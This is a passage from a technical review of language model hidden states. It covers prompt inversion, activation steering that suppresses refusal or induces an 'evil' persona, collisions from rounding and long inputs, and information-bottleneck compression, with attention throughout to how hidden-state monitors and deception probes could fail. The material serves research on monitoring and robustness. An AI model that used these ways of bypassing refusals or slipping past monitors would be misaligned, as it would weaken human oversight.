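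Because the compressed lists are short, Nazir and colleagues could give their network the lists from many steps of the model's response, whereas Morris and colleagues used one. Their method recovered 27% of prompts from Llama 2 with one step, the same as before, and 51% with 32 steps. On the chat version, it recovered 60% of coding prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. The gain came mostly from the extra steps, each of which adds a state that depends on the hidden prompt. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert, with about 33% of prompts recovered at 32 steps.

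Newer attacks need only the text of a response. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to generate text backwards, from response to prompt. Using one response per prompt, it recovered 65% of 100 test prompts exactly for Qwen3-0.6B Chat, but only 17% for Llama-2 7B Chat. The backward model used Qwen's architecture and vocabulary, which probably helped it recover Qwen's prompts. Text also loses information that internal states keep, since many prompts can lead to the reply "Yes".

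All these recovery rates depend heavily on the attacker's training data. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained earlier methods with 15,000 prompts for each of eight datasets. The method of Morris and colleagues then recovered 0.05% of prompts exactly from Llama-2 7B Chat, compared with 23% in the original study. Ye and colleagues' own method reuses the target model as the decoder, which reduces the training data needed by about 80%.

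### Invertible in principle and in practice

Badger also tested practical recovery from a single last-token state on larger existing models and shorter passages. The table gives the percentage of tokens the decoder recovered. BERT large is an older model that processes text in both directions, so the injectivity theorem does not cover it.

| Model and text | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
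|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, web text | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, web text | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| BERT large, web text | 40.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| BERT large, mathematical text | 72.3 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 9.6 |

Recovery gets worse quickly as the text gets longer, and it is better on mathematical text, which is less varied. Badger suggests that length and variety explain why Morris and colleagues did so much better, since their prompts were short instructions. They recovered prompts from a list of next-token probabilities, which is equivalent to a single normalized last-token state. A trained decoder can evidently recover some short prompts exactly from one vector, even though no efficient method is guaranteed to do so.

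Badger checked that his decoders could recover text from a single vector by applying the same procedure to an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a passage into one vector and regenerate it. For 512-token passages, a newly trained decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens from the autoencoder's vector, against about 5% from a language model's. Next-token training therefore produces states that are much harder to decode. But the autoencoder's own decoder, trained together with its encoder, recovered 43.3%, so the new decoder missed some of the information in the vector. The figures for language models are probably underestimates too.

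A monitor has an easier task than these decoders because it needs only a label such as "dangerous", not the whole prompt. That label might be easy to read from a state even if a decoder recovers only 5% of the tokens from it.

### States that no prompt produces

Some vectors in a model's state space are not produced by any prompt, because there are finitely many prompts and infinitely many vectors. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to states is not surjective onto the whole space. This matters because researchers often alter hidden states directly, and the altered states may not correspond to any prompt. In activation steering, they add a fixed vector to a model's states to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing harmful requests. They commonly compute this vector by subtracting the average state for one set of prompts from the average for a contrasting set.

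In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove that steered states almost surely match no prompt. In the earlier toy model, the four prompts had the states 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.2. Adding 0.7 to the state of "bake a cake" gives 1.7, which matches none of them. Adding exactly 1.0 would give the state of "fix a bike", but a randomly chosen vector has zero probability of producing exactly another prompt's state.

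In practice, researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own states rather than choosing them at random. The proof therefore treats the vector as a function of the model's parameters. Averaging and subtracting states preserves real-analyticity, so the squared distance between a steered state of one prompt and an ordinary state of another is also real-analytic. As in the injectivity proof, it is then enough to find one parameter setting where this distance is nonzero. Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting for each way in which two prompts can differ.

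The construction assumes that the prompts in each contrasting set vary in length and that no position has the same token throughout a set. Prompts for chat models usually break the second condition, because they all begin with the same formatting tokens. This problem looks fixable, since tokens that both sets share tend to cancel in the subtraction.

Someone could also deliberately set the steering vector to the exact difference between two prompts' states. Mishra and colleagues prove that if this forces the states to match at one position, they almost surely differ at the next. But these results, like the injectivity theorem, rule out only exact matches, so a very small steering vector could leave a state extremely close to a natural one.

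They therefore measured the distances in three Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used 10 prompts with a vector that suppresses refusal and 10 with a vector that induces an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from the ordinary states but found no match for the steered states, failing at the first token every time. Since the first state depends only on the first token, this rules out any prompt whose states match the steered ones from the first position onward. A prompt with extra text in front could still produce matching states at later positions.

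To look for such prompts, they placed up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. With 32 or more examples, Llama often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its internal states were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The main findings also held for a 4-bit version of Llama, which the theorem does not cover.

The researchers usually recovered the original prompt when they chose the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. Running the model on the recovered prompt produced its unsteered behaviour. Steering had moved the states far from any natural state but left the original prompt easy to identify.

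### What this implies for training monitors

Developers have few natural examples of a model deceiving its users, so they might create some by steering a model towards deception and then train a probe to separate the steered states from ordinary ones. Only the steered states would contain the steering vector, so the probe could get a perfect score by detecting the vector and still miss deception that arises without steering. This is an inference from the non-surjectivity result, not an experimental finding about monitors.

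Experiments on detecting steering make the inference more plausible. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their states. The best detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts outside its training set, with no false alarms on unmodified inputs. Steering can therefore leave a trace that a trained model can detect across many concepts, and a probe might learn the same shortcut.

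The theorem alone doesn't show that such a probe would fail. A probe compresses the state to one score, and a steered state that matches no prompt can still get the same score as a natural one. If steering moves the state in the same direction as natural deception, the probe could generalize well. Developers can test this by adding unrelated vectors of similar size to the negative examples, so that the probe can't separate the classes just by detecting steering. They can then evaluate the probe on deception that ordinary prompts elicit.

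The same caution applies to using steered states only for testing. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that forces a model's answer to begin with "Here". Against a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand internal manipulation, the "Here" attack never succeeded, but steering succeeded on 91% of harmful requests. That experiment measured refusals, but a monitor's detection rate could also differ between steered states and the states that prompts produce.

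## When rounding, compression and long inputs make states collide

The injectivity theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Computers store each parameter and each entry of a hidden state in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, so the proof fails in two places.

The first is the random draw of the starting parameters. All the settings that a computer can store together have measure zero, so the theorem would still be true if every one of them produced collisions. Training has the same problem. Von Strauss notes that when parameters lie on a finite grid, every update is singular in the strict sense because it lands on a set with no volume.

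The second is smoothness. Hardware rounds the result of each operation, so the state changes in small jumps as the parameters change. The distance between two states can therefore be zero across a whole region of parameter values without being zero everywhere.

The earlier toy model, in which two prompts have the states a and b², shows how rounding can cause collisions. Suppose the parameters a and b can each take only the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the computer rounds b² to one decimal place. Each value of b then produces a collision with exactly one value of a, so 11 of the 121 possible settings collide, or 9%, compared with a probability of zero under exact arithmetic. Finer rounding shrinks this share. A real state also has hundreds or thousands of entries that would all have to match, so accidental collisions of this kind should be extremely rare.

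Rounding in the middle of the calculation can also make attention read the wrong token. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from an earlier theoretical design, in which a head finds position i by matching the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length one. In exact arithmetic, the vector for position 7 has its largest dot product with itself. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, keeps only eight significant binary digits. The first entries for positions 6 and 7 are about 0.6975 and 0.7, and both round to 0.6992. The dot product of the two rounded vectors is then about 1.001, while that of position 7's rounded vector with itself is only 0.998, so a lookup for position 7 returns the token at position 6. Trained models weren't designed to look up positions this way, but the example shows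 that rounding can change what a state contains as well as make it less precise.

### More prompts than states

When prompts are long enough, some must collide, because there are more possible prompts than storable states. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers in each hidden state, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 tokens. Each token takes log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits to specify, so an arbitrary full-length prompt takes about 15,990 bits. A last-token state of 768 16-bit numbers holds only 12,288 bits. Some full-length prompts must therefore share a state, whatever the weights are, with an average of more than 2^3,700 prompts per possible state. At 32 bits per number, the state holds 24,576 bits, so this counting argument no longer shows that full-length prompts must collide.

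Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per state, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a maximum context length of 131,072 tokens. Possible prompts therefore outnumber possible states even at 32 bits per number, so some prompts must share a last-token state. The table gives the shortest prompt length at which this is unavoidable.

| Model | Bits per number | Bits per state | Shortest length with forced collisions |
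|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32 | 24,576 | none within its limit |
| GPT-2 Small | 16 | 12,288 | 787 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 131,072 | 7,725 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 65,536 | 3,863 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 32,768 | 1,932 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 16,384 | 966 tokens |

The earlier volume argument showed that some long prompts must have extremely close states in exact arithmetic, and with finite storage some of them must have identical states.

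This limit doesn't apply to the full set of states. Each new token in Llama adds about 17 bits to the prompt but a new 65,536-bit state to each layer, so the states can always hold more bits than the text contains. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, argue that any model needs memory that grows with the length of the text. They used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate probabilities and found that the mutual information between the two halves of passages from old books and Wikipedia grows as a power of the passage's length. A transformer's memory can grow fast enough because it stores keys and values for every earlier position. A monitor that logs one vector per prompt doesn't have this growing memory.

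The count also doesn't show that ordinary prompts collide, because nearly all the prompts in it are random strings of tokens. Ordinary text is far more predictable. If it carried about 3 bits per token, the count would guarantee collisions among typical texts in 16-bit Llama only once they reached nearly 22,000 tokens. Even where collisions must exist, a search might never find one. If GPT-2 scattered prompts evenly over its 2^12,288 possible 16-bit states, an experimenter would have to sample roughly 2^6,144 prompts before expecting two to match. Collisions become a practical concern only if the states of some recognizable kind of prompt cluster together.

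### Long runs of the same token

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a prompt with the same prompt plus a second copy of its last token. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the last-token states of the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the shared text gets longer. They call this representational collapse.

Long inputs can make states collide because attention averages over tokens. In a toy model, the token "0" has the value 0, the token "1" has the value 1, and a single head attends equally to every token. One prompt is a run of zeros followed by one 1, and the other has a second 1 at the end. Both end in "1", so the residual stream at the last position starts at 1, and attention adds the average of the token values. With 99 zeros, attention adds 1/100 in the first prompt and 2/101 in the second, giving states of 1.0100 and 1.0198.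 Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so these states round to 1.0078 and 1.0234 and remain distinct. With 599 zeros, the states are 1.0017 and 1.0033, and both round to exactly 1.

The last tokens have to match, because otherwise the residual connection would carry the difference between them through to the final layer. Lee's (2025) review of this literature, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes the collapse as affecting prompts that are identical except for their last token. The theorem doesn't establish that result, which would be much more worrying.

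The theorem also assumes that the effect of position on attention fades to zero with distance. Adding a token pushes every earlier token one place further from the end, and the proof needs this shift to make almost no difference to faraway tokens. Barbero and colleagues give an example where this fails. If the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one prompt and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other, the attention weights differ by a total of 2(e − 1)/(e + 1) ≈ 0.92, out of a possible 2, no matter how long the prompts are. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez et al., 2025) argues that no standard use of language models satisfies the assumption. In rotary encoding, for instance, the angle of rotation keeps changing with distance. Whether the collapse occurs in real models therefore has to be measured.

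Barbero and colleagues measured how close two such states get in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked the model to count the ones in a sequence of ones, repeated the question with one more digit, and compared the two states in the last layer. At around 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest that the number format could represent. When the sequence consisted of random digits ending in either one or two ones, the states stayed apart at greater lengths, but the distance still tended to fall as the sequence grew.

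They also found an easy remedy. When they asked Gemma to copy a long string of ones, the states for strings of neighbouring lengths collapsed together, but adding a comma after every third digit kept them well separated. Tokenizers sometimes have a similar effect by accident, since they may turn "11111" into fewer than five tokens.

Their tests of Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model in 2024, measured its answers, not its hidden states. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" when the string reached around 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. Replacing the run of ones with alternating digits also helped, as did a hint that the answer wasn't necessarily a 1. The hint couldn't have helped if the model's states had lost the zero altogether, so at least some of these failures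 must come from how the model used its states.

### Routes through the causal mask

Barbero and colleagues explain the advantage of the first digit with a second result, which concerns over-squashing, a term from research on neural networks that operate on graphs. It refers to the loss of information when too many signals pass through one fixed-size vector. They measure how much the final state at the last position, n, would change if the input vector at position i changed slightly, and they derive an upper bound:

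*sensitivity to token i ≤ C × the sum, over all routes from i to n, of the product of the weights along the route*

A route moves up one layer at a time, staying at the same position or moving to a later one. The weight of each move is the attention weight from the later position to the earlier one, divided by a constant that stands in for normalization. Staying in place adds 1 to the weight, for the residual connection. The constant C doesn't depend on i.

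With three tokens and two layers, information from the first token can reach the last position by three routes. It can move there directly in the first layer, stay in place and move in the second, or go through the middle token. Information from the last token has one route, staying in place. In a model with 32 layers, information from a token ten places from the end has more than a billion routes. Lee compares this to a runway, since early tokens have many more chances than late ones to pass on their information.

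However, the bound is a weak guide to what models do. A low bound guarantees that the model is insensitive to a token, but the model can also be insensitive when the bound is high, because the weights on those billion routes may be tiny. Barbero and colleagues also simplify the derivation by treating the attention weights as independent of the input. The last token has only one route, but it is a strong one, because the residual connection carries the token's vector forward even if attention adds nothing.

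Pasten and colleagues changed digits in a string of zeros and checked whether the model's next token changed. Changes near the end had the most effect and changes near the beginning had almost none, which is the opposite of what route-counting suggests. Barbero and colleagues allow for this, since they expect trained models to attend more to recent tokens. But then the bound is consistent with either result, and a token's position alone doesn't determine how well its information survives.

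Mixing can also increase with depth. In rank collapse, the states at all positions in a prompt converge through the layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proves that rank collapse implies representational collapse, and describes rank collapse as a much stronger condition that really occurs only in linear systems. Transformers contain nonlinear steps, and they also tend to put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Lee suggests that this may slow the mixing by using attention that would otherwise blend the other tokens together.

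Lee gives a similar explanation for pause tokens, which are meaningless extra tokens that developers train a model to process before it answers. Placing them after the prompt gives information from the last real tokens more positions to pass through. As this explanation predicts, pause tokens work better there than at the beginning. However, they also give the model more computation, which could explain the benefit on its own.

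### One changed token in a long prompt

A monitor's operator would care more about a long document in which a single word makes the request dangerous than about counting ones. Pasten and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this case. It concerns pairs of prompts with the same length and the same last token. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that if two such prompts differ in at most δ of their positions, their next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on prompt length. The proof bounds the difference between the last-token states in every layer, so the result also applies to hidden states.

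Changing one token in an n-token prompt changes 1/n of it. As n grows, that fraction eventually falls below any fixed δ, and the two prompts' last-token states become closer than any given rounding step. The theorem requires only that the model's operations are continuous and that its position encodings stay within fixed bounds, as rotary encodings do. The effect of position doesn't have to fade with distance.

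But the theorem doesn't specify how long a prompt has to be for a difference to fade. A head can delay the dilution by giving the important token a much higher score than the others. If its score is 10 higher than every other token's, the important token receives e^10/(e^10 + 9,999), or 69%, of the attention in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, but only about 2% in a prompt of a million. The length at which a difference fades therefore depends on how sharply the model has learned to attend to it.

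Pasten and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the effect matters at practical input lengths. In the first, they prompted models to continue a string of 190 zeros. Changing one zero to a 1 never altered the next token in any model. This is weak evidence of merging, because a model could represent the 1 and still sensibly continue with 0.

The second experiment is more telling, because the correct answer changed. It used 100 Python functions and a broken copy of each, made by replacing a single token, for example "=" with "for". The models had to say whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers for the correct and broken versions in only 21% of cases, and Microsoft's phi-4 never did. Larger versions of Gemma 3, released in 2025, gave different answers more often than smaller ones.

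However, a model can give the same answer from different states, so it may have represented the error without using it. All sizes of Gemma 3 share the same basic attention design, so the improvement with size suggests that training and capacity were the limiting factors at these lengths. Newer models may do far better.

There is some direct evidence that dilution contributes. When Pasten and colleagues multiplied the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, n, the models became much more sensitive to changes in the string of zeros. The scaling turns a lead of g into g × log n, so the leading token's weight is n^g times that of each competitor. If g is above 1, this ratio grows faster than the number of competitors, and the leading token's share of attention rises with length. The theorem also no longer applies to the scaled model, because the scores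 have no fixed bound.

States can also be close together in short prompts if the tokens are hard to tell apart. *TIDE* (2026) reports that distinct tokens in similar contexts, above all numerals, can have nearly indistinguishable states even in the last layer. It attributes this to rare tokens, whose embeddings get so few useful updates in training that they remain small and noisy. Later layers can't easily separate such states. If a feed-forward step amplifies differences by at most a factor L, two inputs δ apart come out at most Lδ apart, and a larger L would also amplify every other small disturbance. *TIDE* proposes adding a separate lookup table that supplies the token's identity again at every layer.

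### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Quantization saves memory by storing numbers in fewer bits. Experiments on whether it causes collisions seem to conflict. Nikolaou and colleagues compressed the weights of several models to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss compressed hidden states and found none at 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs of prompts at 4 bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

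These results are compatible because they concern different numbers. When a developer quantizes only the weights, the model usually converts them back to 16-bit numbers for each multiplication, and the hidden states keep their normal precision. The result is a slightly different model, and every prompt runs through it. In the toy example with a and b, quantizing the weights moves the parameters to a nearby point, which would lie on the collision curve only by coincidence. The number of storable states also stays the same. Weight quantization could still cause a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, which is most plausible for rare tokens whose embeddings were already nearly equal.

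Nikolaou and colleagues go further and say that quantization more than doubles the smallest distance between states, but their figures only partly support this. With 8-bit weights, the smallest distance in the last layer was 5.2 times the full-precision figure in Llama-3.1-8B and about 2.4 times in Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini. With 4-bit weights, it was 1.8 times in Llama, 1.5 times in Mistral and 2.1 times in Phi. These ratios don't show that quantized models separate prompts better, because the state vectors may also have become longer.

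Rounding hidden states after the model has computed them can make different states identical. Von Strauss ran the models at normal precision, saved the last-token states and rounded the saved copies. For each layer, he found R, the largest absolute value of any entry in any state, and rounded every entry to the nearest multiple of 2R/(2^b − 1), where b is the number of bits.

A few very large entries can make this scheme too coarse to distinguish small ones. Suppose R is 30 and two prompts have the states (30, 1.5, −0.8) and (30, −1.2, 0.9). At 8 bits, the rounding step is about 0.24 and the states remain different. At 4 bits, the step is 4, so every entry with magnitude below 2 becomes 0 and the two states become identical. Von Strauss acknowledges this weakness and suggests clipping extreme values or using a separate scale for each coordinate. His collision count therefore applies to a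 simple form of 4-bit storage, and better schemes might produce far fewer collisions.

Collisions were concentrated in the deeper layers, and near-collisions also rose sharply in the last third of the model. The 1,713 colliding pairs could come from as few as about 60 prompts that all share one rounded state, or from as many as 3,426 prompts that collided two by two. The states must occupy a very small part of the available space, since 17 bits are enough to give each of 100,000 prompts its own label and a 4-bit Llama state has 16,384.

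An operator can check in advance whether a given rounding step is safe. Rounding moves each entry by at most half a step, so it moves a state with d entries by at most √d/2 steps. Keeping that below half the separation margin, m, rules out collisions, so a step is safe when

*step size < m/√d*

In Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so the condition requires R to be below about 2m at 8 bits and about m/8 at 4 bits. Von Strauss reports that the 8-bit condition fits his measurements in every layer, while the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared. However, he estimates m from the closest 1% of prompts, and a strict guarantee would require using the single closest pair. The condition is also conservative because it assumes that rounding pushes two states directly towards each other, so many step sizes that fail it would not cause collisions.

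The effect of rounding on monitoring depends on where it happens. If two prompts have identical last-token states in the final layer of the running model, the model must assign them the same next-token probabilities. The monitor then misses a difference that the model can't use for that token either, though the model may still recover it from earlier positions when predicting later tokens. When only the saved copies are rounded, as Von Strauss's were, the model still uses a distinction that the monitor's records no longer contain.

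### Distance per changed token

The separation margin takes no account of how different two prompts are. Von Strauss therefore also estimates a co-Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest distance between two states per token of difference between their prompts:

*α = the minimum, over all pairs of different prompts s and s′, of ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / d(s, s′)*

Here F(s) is the last-token state of prompt s at a given layer, and d(s, s′) is the number of positions where the equal-length prompts s and s′ have different tokens. If two prompts differ at 400 positions and their states are 20 apart, the ratio is 0.05. A small α means some pairs of prompts can differ in many tokens while their states remain fairly close.

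He couldn't check every pair, so he sampled 50,000 pairs per layer and reported the 1st percentile of their ratios. As with the margin, he divided this value by the average length of the states. For Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion, he measured the last layer with prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. The constant tended to shrink as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models, while the normalized margin stayed fairly stable. Llama models generally had higher values than Qwen models at comparable depths. Rounding the states to 4 bits markedly reduced the constant in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

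Von Strauss takes the shrinkage as a sign that a fixed edit moves the state less in a longer prompt, but his measurements don't test this directly. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so d(s, s′) is close to the full length of the prompt. If the distance between their states stays the same while the length doubles, the ratio halves, so much of the reported decline could come from the larger denominator. In the small GPT-2 model he trained, the constant was about 0.002. Two states a normalized distance of 1 apart would give that value if their prompts differed at 500 positions.

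Nikolaou and colleagues also compared distances between states at different prompt lengths, in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. The smallest distance rose quickly over the first few tokens and then levelled off, so the states of unrelated texts did not get closer as the texts got longer. A better test of von Strauss's interpretation would be to change one token, lengthen the text around it and measure how far the state moves. The Gemma 7B experiment with repeated digits comes closest to this design, and the distance there shrank almost to the limit of the number format.

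## How much information about the input each layer keeps

Many researchers describe training as a kind of compression, in which each layer discards whatever in the input doesn't help with the prediction. The injectivity theorem seems to leave no room for this. If every prompt X has its own state Z, knowing the state removes all uncertainty about the prompt, so

*I(X; Z) = H(X)*

In exact arithmetic, the last-token state carries as much information about the input after the last block as after the first, and training doesn't change this amount, so it can't be used to measure compression. Several groups that reported a fall in the information in a network's layers, during training or with depth, were measuring a different quantity.

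### Eight prompts in two clusters

Suppose a model accepts eight equally likely prompts, and its state is a single number. Four prompts are about cooking and produce the states 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. The other four are about bombs and produce the states 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03. All eight states differ, so the state carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the prompt.

If we sort the states into bins of width 2, all numbers from 0 up to 2 count as one value, those from 2 up to 4 as another, and so on. The eight states fill only two bins, and knowing the bin gives 1 bit of information about the input. The table shows how this amount depends on the bin width, for this model and for a second one whose states lie at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 7.5.

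| Bin width | Two tight clusters | Evenly spaced states |
|---|---|---|
| no binning | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.01 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.02 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

If training turned the second model into the first, an experimenter using bins of width 2 would measure a fall in information from 2 bits to 1, while the exact information stayed at 3 bits. Binned information measures how tightly the states cluster relative to the bin width.

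The coarse bins keep the full 1 bit of information about the topic, but they put "build a bomb", at 5.03, in the same bin as the other three bomb prompts. A monitor with a threshold of 5.025 on the exact state could still distinguish that prompt from the others.

### The information bottleneck

The idea that a good representation should merge inputs comes from the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 1999. Let Y be whatever the network has to predict. The best representation Z is the one that minimizes

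*I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)*

The first term penalizes information kept about the input, the second rewards information kept about the target, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. If Y is the topic in the toy model, keeping all eight states distinct retains 3 bits about the input and 1 bit about the topic, which gives 3 − β. Keeping only the two clusters gives 1 − β, and merging everything gives 0. The two clusters give the lowest value whenever β is above 1, and the eight distinct states never do.

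Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that the layers of a well-trained network should approach this optimum. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a small network that sorted 4,096 synthetic inputs, each a string of 12 bits, into two classes. Its layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron applied tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and calculated the information from the binned outputs throughout training.

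Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the layers gained information about the class during a short fitting phase of training, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small sample of the training data. They believed that compression was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting.

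### Compression or clustering

The first objection was to the use of tanh. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019). When they replaced tanh with ReLU, they found no compression in the ReLU layers. They got the same result with larger networks trained on handwritten digits.

A single neuron shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight w and applies tanh, and the input is equally likely to be ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 or ±2. With 30 bins and w = 0.05, the outputs are all close to zero and fall into four bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. At w = 1, each output has its own bin, and the estimate is 3 bits. At w = 10, every output is close to −1 or 1, so the outputs occupy only two bins and the estimate drops to 1 bit. Weights tend to grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls. In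 exact arithmetic, the eight outputs differ at all three weights. With 32-bit numbers, however, a computer would round the outputs for 1, 1.5 and 2 to exactly 1 at w = 10, so extreme saturation can also make different inputs produce identical outputs. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading as the weight grows.

Saxe and colleagues note that the bins are not part of the network, which never rounds its outputs to 30 values. They also saw comparable compression when they used the whole training set for each step, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it, and they found networks that generalized well without compressing. But when they built a task in which part of the input was irrelevant, the hidden layers lost information about that part even as the total information about the input rose. By their measure, a layer can therefore lose information a monitor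 needs while keeping more information overall.

The dispute over activation functions continued with *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which adjusted the bins to each network's range of outputs. It reports some compression with several functions that do not saturate at both ends, including Swish, another name for the SiLU function used in many language models. Tanh still compressed the most. Individual ReLU networks varied, and the average over 50 of them had no distinct phases.

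*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the fall in the binned estimates depended on the size of the bins. Networks like the one from 2017 are injective on a finite set of inputs for all weights except a set of measure zero, so the exact information can't fall. When Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins, the estimate for that network approached the full 12 bits throughout training.

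They then made the noise part of the network by adding a random number to each hidden neuron's output. When this noise was small, a digit classifier made about 50 errors with or without it. In such a network, the information a layer keeps about the input is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be told apart despite the noise. This information fell when training drew inputs of the same class together, and the noise-free networks formed the same kind of clusters. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a later account from within the information bottleneck programme, accepts this explanation.

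Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided arbitrary bins in another way. They trained networks whose neurons could output only a limited set of values, so they could count the distinct states exactly. Only the last hidden layer and the output layer compressed in tanh networks, and only the output layer did in ReLU networks. Binning therefore does not fully explain the compression in the original experiment, though that compression was less general than its discoverers had believed. Networks with many neurons per layer lost no information, even at low precision. This last result is more relevant to language models, which have thousands of numbers in each state, and it fits von Strauss's failure to find collisions at 8 bits.

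### An estimator for large language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, revived the theory for language models, which they describe as a form of lossy compression. Binning every number in every state would take too much memory, so they used an estimator called soft entropy, which works as follows:

1. Scale every hidden state to length one, so that only its direction remains.
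2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each state and each reference point, divide it by a small constant, and apply softmax. Each state now has 100 weights that sum to one, with the largest on the reference points nearest to it in direction.
4. Average the weights over all the tokens in the sample. This gives one distribution for each layer.
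5. Compute the entropy of each distribution, divide it by log 100, the largest possible value, and average over the layers.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 using only the states that share a label, such as every state at the token "bomb". Average the results over all the labels, weighted by how common they are, and subtract this from the figure in step 5.

The estimated mutual information between the labels and the states is the entropy of the overall average distribution minus the average entropy of each label's distribution. Suppose there are two reference points, and the labels are two equally common tokens, "cake" and "bomb". States at "cake" have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two points, and states at "bomb" have 0.1 and 0.9. The overall average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each token's distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. The true mutual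 information is 1 bit, because the state always reveals the token.

With 100 reference points, the estimate for a layer can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. At 3 bits per token, a passage of 512 tokens contains about 1,500 bits, so the estimate couldn't show that a state identifies the whole passage, even if it does. The estimator also treats two states as identical if they point in the same direction but have different lengths. Conklin and colleagues hold the text constant and use the estimates to compare models, and they don't claim to measure the true entropy of the states.

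### Cutting the context short

The ideal label for a state would be the entire text before it, but most long passages occur only once, so there would be no group of states to average. Conklin and colleagues therefore shorten the label, which they call back-off. In "how to build a bomb", the label for the state at "bomb" can be "bomb", "a bomb", "build a bomb" or "to build a bomb", but the state itself stays the same. They also label the state with the same number of tokens that follow it, and treat those as the target Y.

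Complexity here means I(X; Z), the information a state Z carries about the preceding text X, and expressivity means I(Y; Z), the information it carries about the coming text Y. "Optimality" is expressivity divided by complexity, and a model is close to optimal in this sense when the ratio is close to 1. The ratio can't exceed 1 because the state depends on the coming text only through the preceding text, so by the data-processing inequality it can't carry more information about the coming text than about the preceding text.

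That argument requires labels that contain the full preceding text. A state at "bomb" also depends on words outside a one-token or four-token label, and these words can help to predict what comes next. A state that contained a good guess at the next token and nothing about the current one would have a ratio far above 1. Conklin and colleagues attribute the few ratios above 1 in their four-token results to sparse data, which may be correct, but shortening the labels also removes the guarantee that the ratio cannot exceed 1. They use the line where the two quantities are equal in place of the true information bottleneck curve, which they could not compute for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens, so "optimally compressed" means close to this line.

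### Two phases in OLMo2

OLMo2 is a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. Conklin and colleagues applied their estimator to these copies, using 10,000 samples of web text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the following tokens rose quickly at first. Complexity then fell slowly for most of training, and the ratio moved towards 1 as the prediction error levelled off. The pattern was the same with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with two other collections of text.

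Complexity fell while expressivity held steady with one-token labels, but both fell with labels of three or four tokens. The researchers suggest that longer stretches of preceding and following text are so statistically similar that a model can't compress one without compressing the other.

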